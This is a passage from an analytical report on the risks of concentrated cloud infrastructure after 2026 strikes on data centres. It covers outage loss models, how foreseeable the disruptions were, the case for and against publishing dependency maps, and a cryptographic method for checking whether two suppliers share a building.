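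For each customer, the model follows an outage through three periods. The customer loses money at the full rate until its backup plan starts, then at a reduced rate until the cloud returns, and then at a rate that falls steadily to zero as work gets back to normal. If *T* is the length of the outage, *U* the time until the backup starts, *V* the recovery time afterwards and *b* the share of the loss that remains with the backup running, the total loss, measured in days of full loss, is

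*U* + *b*(*T* − *U*) + *bV*/2.

For example, in a ten-day outage followed by four days of recovery, a customer whose backup starts after two days and removes 60% of the loss would lose the equivalent of 2 + 3.2 + 0.8 = 6 full days. Without a backup, it would lose 12.

Few of the numbers in the model come from actual disasters:

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Average outage | 2 days, or 5 for comparison | Assumption |
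| Customers with no backup that works in time | 20% | Close to a 2018 report by the insurance market Lloyd's |
| Average time until other customers' backups start | 2.1 days | The same report |
| Loss that remains with a backup running | 30% to 50% | Based on the same report |
| Yearly chance of an ordinary interruption | 22% to 81%, depending on the cloud company | Chosen after reading the same report |

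Lopez and Nkameni applied these inputs to 5,000 invented small and medium-sized firms and five cloud companies. They also varied the spread of outage lengths around the two-day average, from a mixture of very short and very long outages to mostly outages of about two days. This changed the average loss by only about 7%, from €5,770 to €6,180. The loss was higher when most outages lasted close to two days, partly because backups had time to reduce the losses from very long outages.

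In the version between those two extremes, customers whose backup started in time lost about €5,300 on average, 15% less than the €6,200 the others lost. This difference considerably understates the benefit of backups for outages of equal length, because outages averaged 2.8 days in the first group and 1.4 in the second. The first group's outages were longer because a backup can start in time only if the outage lasts long enough.

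The researchers say their inputs are scenario assumptions, not estimates of the real risk from any cloud company, and that the model is not meant to predict a catastrophe's probability or cost. The model works for its purpose of showing an insurer when too many of its customers rely on one cloud, but its stress scenario is a poor match for a physical attack. In that scenario, every customer of a cloud company loses service, but the average outage lasts two or five days. In the Gulf, AWS lost only two of its many regions, but for months. Even with the five-day average and the spread of outage lengths that allows the most long outages, only about one outage in 5,000 in the model would last more than 180 days.

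Putting 180 days into the formula wouldn't fix this. The loss would keep growing every day, as if a customer's backup never became a full replacement. In fact, most AWS customers eventually moved elsewhere. In the model, the length of an outage also has no effect on how quickly backups start. But after an attack, many displaced customers want the same spare chips, so backups may start slowest in the longest outages. An insurer could adapt the model by replacing cloud companies with regions or groups of regions in the same conflict, adding a date by which customers have moved for good, and making backups slower when many customers need them at once.

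### What public records showed before the strikes

It is easy to look back and find warnings of everything that happened. A fairer test uses only documents published before the strikes, and also counts what they would have led a forecaster to get wrong. On that test, public records were a good guide to how services could fail but a poor guide to who would be affected:

| Effect in 2026 | Foreseeable from public records? | What was missing |
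|---|---|---|
| Losing two UAE zones disrupted the whole region | Yes, if someone asked what would happen | Whether an attacker would hit two |
| Some customers had few legal places to move their data | Yes | Which customers, and for which functions |
| Bahrain failed as a refuge from the UAE | Partly | How far the war would spread |
| Customers of UAE banks had trouble with digital services | Partly | Which region each bank used, and for what |
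| Yandex's apps failed in other countries | Partly | Where the apps for those countries ran |
| Glucose monitoring services had problems | Probably not | Which functions needed a remote server |
| AWS needed months for repairs | As a possibility | The extent of the damage |
| Yandex lost 2.84% of cloud customers' data | Not the figure | How many customers had backups |

The first row required only public information. AWS had published how far apart its zones were and which accidents they were meant to withstand, and the three UAE zones were known to be in one fairly small country. The information for the second row was also public years ahead. All Things Distributed's *Continuing our investment in the Middle East* (2021) announced that the UAE region would let customers with data residency requirements keep their data in the country. Those customers would be the hardest to move abroad if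 the region failed.

The records revealed much less about individual institutions, as the banks show. All Things Distributed's *Expanding the cloud to the Middle East* (2019) and Amazon's 2019 and 2021 releases all named Emirates NBD as an AWS customer. Four UAE banks later reportedly had intermittent outages, and Emirates NBD was the only one of them on the releases' customer lists. A forecaster who used those lists would have identified one of the four, a recall of 25%. To calculate precision as well, the forecaster would need to know which of the other listed companies lost service.

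Even naming the right bank would have been a weak prediction. AWS did not open its UAE region until 2022, so Emirates NBD must have been using a different AWS region in 2019. The lists do not show whether it used AWS for its mobile app, marketing or testing new software. Nobody has established that AWS caused the bank's trouble in 2026, so the forecast may have been right by coincidence.

The same records could also have produced forecasts that were too pessimistic. AWS customers in the UAE that ran in several zones did not stop after the first strike, and most customers did not stay offline until AWS finished its repairs. A forecast that assumed either outcome for every customer would have overestimated the outage.

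It was therefore reasonable to expect a supervisor to ask banks, before March 2026, what they would do if AWS lost its whole UAE region, and whether their fallback was in Bahrain. It would be unfair to expect the supervisor to have predicted which apps would fail or when they would return. Even AWS, with engineers near the site, at first expected recovery within hours.

### Forecasts that an incomplete map can support

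The most defensible forecasts are conditional, such as "If this region is lost, these services will stop unless they have a tested backup elsewhere." Such a forecast requires a map and a failure rule, but no estimate of how likely an attack is. That probability depends on politics and military decisions, and records of equipment failures don't help estimate it. Intelligence agencies or experienced forecasters may be able to give a rough figure. It should be kept separate from the calculation of reach so that either can be revised without changing the other.

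A mapmaker can also defend a forecast that two named services would fail together, if there is evidence that both need the same system. This forecast is useful even if nobody knows how many people use the services. Forecasts of the number of affected users need a range, with the assumption behind each end. Since recovery time is uncertain, the customer can plan for several cases, such as recovery after a day, after a month or not at all, and check which functions would be down for longer than is tolerable in each.

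Analysts can rarely defend a single figure for the number of people affected by an attack, or a recovery date given before anyone has inspected the damage. A precise figure often comes from multiplying a supplier's total customers by a guess at the share affected. Knowing that Yandex Cloud has 64,000 customers, for example, gives an analyst no reason to choose 20,000 over 50,000 as the number who lost service.

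For the loss of A, the hospital could write: "At North's peak, between 35% and 100% of the two providers' requests would go unserved. The figure would be 100% if South's sign-in system runs in A, and we think there is a 20% chance that it does. Our doctors should plan to write notes by hand from the first hour, and we should not count on A reopening within a month." The hospital should date the forecast, keep a copy, and revise it when South answers.

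## Deciding who may see the map

The hospital can't settle its forecast until South says where its systems run. South has a reason to refuse, since any customer it tells could pass the information on. A map that shows a bank which suppliers share a building could also help an attacker choose that building as a target.

### The case for secrecy

In the Council on Foreign Relations article, Martin describes most data centres as above ground, fixed in place and hard to conceal, and puts their historical average size at about 100,000 square feet. In October 2026, Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the subsea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. Operators can do little to hide the buildings, but they can keep quiet about who depends on each building. A published dependency map would reveal that for many buildings at once.

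An attacker could use a leaked map the same day, while customers would need months to find and test another supplier. Repairs are also slow. Meduza's *Russia’s Digital Development Ministry proposes placing strategically important data centers underground* (2026) cites an estimate of up to six months to replace the equipment that Yandex lost. Nobody can withdraw a leaked map, and parts of it would stay accurate for years because buildings outlast leases.

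Secrecy may also produce better records. A supplier that expects its answers to become public will give vague ones or none, which makes even the supervisor's private map worse. Supervisors and large customers can ask for the details in confidence, so publishing them would mostly add readers who can't act on the information, and perhaps a few who would misuse it.

### The case for disclosure

*Icebergs in the Clouds* (Ford, 2012) describes an application that keeps copies of its data with two cloud companies, each of which uses several sites. Both companies buy their network connections from the same third company, and commercial secrecy keeps the application's owner from finding out. If the network company fails, the owner loses access to both copies. Ford feared that such hidden links could build up across the industry until a large failure exposed them, as happened with debt in the financial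 crisis. Such a failure can happen without an attack, and software faults and power cuts are much more common than missile strikes.

Secrecy also weakens the incentive to build independent services. An AI company that pays for separate buildings can't easily prove it, so a cheaper rival that shares a building with competitors looks just as safe. Governments can also lack this information. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, wants the Australian government to map and audit which defence and intelligence work depends on foreign-owned commercial infrastructure. Such an audit doesn't have to reveal locations, and the country's planned top-secret cloud will run at undisclosed sites.

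A simple calculation shows what the disagreement turns on. Suppose 100 institutions unknowingly depend on a building that has a chance *p* of being lost in a given year. Disclosure lets a share *f* of them arrange a backup that works, but raises the chance of losing the building by a share *r*. The expected number cut off changes from 100*p* to

100*p*(1 + *r*)(1 − *f*),

which is an improvement if *r* < *f*/(1 − *f*). If half the institutions can arrange a backup, disclosure helps unless it at least doubles the risk to the building. If only a tenth can, perhaps because spare chips are scarce, an increase of just over 11% is enough to make disclosure harmful. The original risk *p* cancels out, so people can disagree about how likely an attack is and still agree about disclosure.

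On the first day nobody has a new backup, so *f* is zero and no benefit offsets any extra risk. That is a good reason to privately tell the institutions that depend on the building well before publishing anything. Telling only them provides most of the benefit while avoiding most of the added risk, which comes from telling everyone else. Security researchers similarly give a software maker time to repair a flaw before they announce it.

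### Whether obscurity protects a data centre

After the attacks of September 2001, some US agencies removed maps and other geographic data from public view. Two agencies then asked the research organisation RAND how much such data could help an attacker. In *America's Publicly Available Geospatial Information*, Baker, Lachman and colleagues (2004) report searching more than 5,000 federal websites and examining the 629 datasets that seemed most likely to describe critical sites. Fewer than 6% looked useful to an attacker, and fewer than 1% looked both useful and hard to replace from other sources. They found none that was essential to an attacker.

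The researchers distinguish between choosing a target and planning an attack. Anyone choosing a target has plenty of public information, but planning an attack takes current details of a site's layout and security, which are rarely public. They suggest judging each dataset by whether it would help an attacker, whether the attacker could get the same information elsewhere, and whether the security gained by hiding it outweighs the cost to its other users. Different parts of a dependency map get different results on this test:

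| Entry on the map | Use to an attacker | Available elsewhere? | Sensible treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of a large data centre | Choosing a target | Usually | Hiding it achieves little |
| Companies that rent space there | Choosing a target | Sometimes, in filings or news reports | Share in confidence |
| Essential functions that would stop | Choosing the most harmful target | Rarely | Restrict to the few who need it |
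| Whether two suppliers share any building | Slight, if the building is not named | Rarely | Tell customers of both |
| Layout and security measures | Planning an attack | Rarely | Leave off the map |

The last row costs a mapmaker nothing, because no calculation of reach needs to know where the guards stand.

The RAND study is 22 years old and focused mainly on terrorists. A government with satellites and spies needs public maps less, so hiding an address from it achieves even less. But software can now collect scattered public facts much faster than the researchers could in 2004, so a finished map may be sensitive even if every entry came from a public source.

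Yandex provides a recent, though imperfect, test of whether hiding locations protects data centres. On 8 October 2026, RBC-Ukraine (2026) relayed a finding by the Russian news outlet Verstka that Yandex had blurred all four of its cloud data centres on its own satellite map. A drone attack had set one of the four on fire that day, and strikes hit two more within days. Blurring did not protect them, but nobody outside Yandex knows when it blurred the images. It may have done so only after the first strike, when older images and other companies' maps were already in circulation.

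Secrecy therefore seems to offer large data centres little protection, but it can still hide who depends on them. A satellite image may show cooling equipment on a roof, but not that a hospital's note-taking would stop if the building went offline. It is harder to say whether attackers would act on a list of these dependencies, since the strikes of 2026 went ahead without a published one.

### Arrangements in use

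Four existing arrangements share parts of the map with different people:

| Arrangement | Who learns what | Who is left out | What a leak would expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidential supervisory register | Supervisors see which suppliers and subcontractors financial firms use | Hospitals, the public, and each firm as regards the others | Shared suppliers, mostly by company and country |
| US protection for volunteered information | Government staff and approved contractors see what companies choose to submit | Customers, and everyone if a company submits nothing | Possibly weaknesses and recovery plans at particular sites |
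| Disclosure under contract | A customer sees its own supplier's regions or buildings | Small customers, and people who rely on the customer | One supplier's sites |
| Published totals | Everyone sees shares by country or sector | Anyone who needs an answer about two particular suppliers | Little, unless a group is so small that readers can identify its members |

A bank that files the EU's register of suppliers gets no combined map in return. If several banks rely on the same subcontractor, the supervisor can raise the problem with each one without revealing the others. Because the register lists countries instead of buildings, a leak would show an attacker which companies matter but not which buildings hold their equipment. If supervisors add a code for each building, they should store the list that matches codes to addresses in a separate system.

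The US tries to overcome companies' reluctance to share. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2006), a company can submit information about weaknesses, past failures and recovery plans to CISA, the US infrastructure security agency. The permitted uses include "interdependency study". The information is exempt from freedom-of-information requests as soon as CISA receives it. Without the company's written consent, no agency can use it for unrelated regulation, and nobody can use it directly in a civil lawsuit. A federal employee who knowingly leaks it faces a fine, up to a year in prison, and dismissal.

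These protections apply only to information that a company volunteers. According to CISA (2023), the information must also not be customarily public, and a company can't submit it in place of something a regulator requires. A company whose building supports several rival AI services may see little reason to volunteer that fact. If it does, its customers still won't see the submission. CISA can use the information to issue warnings, even to the public, but must take steps to protect the company's identity and business secrets. It can do this in a general warning to check where a backup's sign-in system runs, but it is much harder to warn customers that two particular suppliers share a building without identifying either.

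Contracts give the customer the most useful detail, but they create the most copies of it. Suppose a supplier sends its list of buildings to 50 customers, and each has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking it in a given year. The chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.995⁵⁰ ≈ 22%. With 1,000 customers, it is more than 99%. A central register means fewer copies, but a single leak from it could expose every supplier. A supplier with many customers should therefore assume that anything it tells all of them will become public, and identify its buildings by code instead of address.

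Published totals can inform a public debate without much risk. *Data centre warfare* (2026), by DIESL, a research group led by Vili Lehdonvirta of Aalto University and Oxford, appeared in the week after the strikes on Yandex. It estimates that only about 5% of Russian public-sector domains depend directly on Yandex. That figure excludes indirect dependence, such as a ministry whose supplier uses Yandex. The paper also finds organisations in Central Asia, Belarus and Moldova that use Yandex's email and DNS services, which suggests that supervisors there should look at their own exposure.

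Totals can still expose a single organisation if readers can subtract one from another. If one table shows that 12 of a region's hospitals depend on a supplier and another shows that 11 of its public hospitals do, anyone who knows the region has only one private hospital can work out that it depends on the supplier too. Publishers can prevent this by merging small groups and checking each new table against the old ones.

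### Calls for disclosure and government action

The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry association, has called on AI providers to disclose the computing facilities they share. Such disclosure would have helped customers who used Claude and kept Grok as a backup without knowing about the Memphis lease. The proposal is sound if it means telling customers which pairs of services overlap. A public list of the shared buildings would be a mistake, because it would identify the sites whose loss would affect several companies. The disclosure should also cover more than AI chips, or it would miss links such as South's sign-in system.

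No large AI company is known to have publicly accepted or rejected the proposal by early December 2026. The companies could reasonably object that competitors would learn their costs and capacity, but that objection is weaker if they only have to give a yes-or-no answer in confidence.

Governments have mostly tried to protect the data centre buildings. In March 2026, *When the Cloud Becomes a Target* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek) urged governments to spread data centres out, treat them as critical infrastructure and look beyond cybersecurity. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* reports that experts told a US House subcommittee in June that the federal government should do more to prevent attacks on data centres, and that the UK was considering new cybersecurity rules for them. Even if operators spread their data centres out, customers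 would need to know whether their suppliers had chosen the same sites.

Russia has gone further. Antoniuk (2026), in *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats*, describes an August decree that lets the government temporarily take over critical infrastructure if its operators fail to protect it. Meduza, citing the newspaper Kommersant, reports that in October the digital ministry approved recommendations that sort critical data centres into three categories by the consequences of an attack. The top category covers sites whose damage could disrupt key government functions for an hour or more. The ministry wants those sites underground or in bunkers, and data centres in general to be less visible from the air. Trapnell (2026), in *Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans*, quotes the minister as preferring to move data centres underground rather than abroad.

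Officials can't sort data centres this way without knowing which functions depend on each one, so the policy requires a dependency map. The list of top-category sites would be among the most sensitive parts of that map, and construction could reveal some of it, since a new bunker suggests that a site is important. These measures wouldn't help a Russian business find out whether its two cloud suppliers share a building.

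### Answering an overlap question without revealing a location

To decide whether South is a useful backup for North, the hospital needs to know only whether losing one building would stop both. If landlords gave each building a random code that all its tenants used, a trusted third party, such as a supervisor or an auditor, could answer in two steps:

1. Each supplier lists the codes of every building whose loss would, by itself, stop its service. A building with a working substitute elsewhere stays off the list.
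2. The auditor checks whether any code is on both lists and tells the hospital only "yes" or "no".

North's list contains A, and South's contains A and B, so the answer is yes. A "no" would mean that losing any one building could not stop both services. Losing two still might, and if only one service stopped, the surviving supplier could lack capacity.

The weak point is the auditor, who would hold every supplier's list. *Heading Off Correlated Failures through Independence-as-a-Service* (Zhai, Chen and colleagues, 2014) describes a system that measures how independent two cloud services are. If the companies won't share their records, the system uses cryptography to count the entries their lists have in common, so the auditor doesn't need to hold the lists.

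Addresses have to be scrambled using secrets that only the suppliers know, yet the same building must still produce the same result. If the scrambling used only a public formula, anyone with a list of data centre addresses could scramble them all and look for matches. Russia, for example, had 181 data centres in February 2026, according to figures that Antoniuk cites, and scrambling 181 addresses would take less than a second.

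Ordinary powers of numbers can do this. The suppliers agree on a prime number and a public way to turn each building code into a number. Each supplier then raises the numbers to its own secret power and keeps only the remainder after dividing by the prime. Suppose the prime is 23, A becomes 5 and B becomes 6, North's secret power is 3 and South's is 7:

| List | After the supplier's own power | After the other supplier's power |
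|---|---:|---:|
| North: A | 10 | 14 |
| South: A | 17 | 14 |
| South: B | 3 | 4 |

Each supplier applies its secret power to the other's list, shuffles the results and sends them to the auditor. Both suppliers' entries for A become 14, because raising a number to the third power and then the seventh gives the same result as the reverse order. The auditor finds one match without learning which building it is. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long, so nobody can work out the secret powers by trial and error.

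The auditor should not tell the suppliers the result. North has only one building on its list, so a match would reveal to North that its competitor relies on A. The auditor also has to control who may ask. Someone posing as a supplier could submit a list with one known building and learn which services depend on it. It would be safer to accept only verified suppliers, answer only customers who have contracts with both suppliers, and keep a log of every question.

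Cryptography can't correct a false list. If South's staff leave the sign-in system off their list, the auditor will report no overlap, and the hospital may trust that answer more than the salesperson's. The auditor should compare some lists with landlords' records of their tenants and ask for failover test results. Because leases change, suppliers should submit new lists whenever they move something essential. The auditor should then check for overlap again and notify the hospital if the answer changes.

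After the 2026 strikes, the hospital should ask about substations and areas that one war could reach, as well as buildings. The same method works with codes for these. Each extra answer reveals slightly more about where a supplier is, but a "yes" for an area the size of several countries reveals very little. The hospital could ask about a third supplier in the same way before paying £20,000 a year for it.
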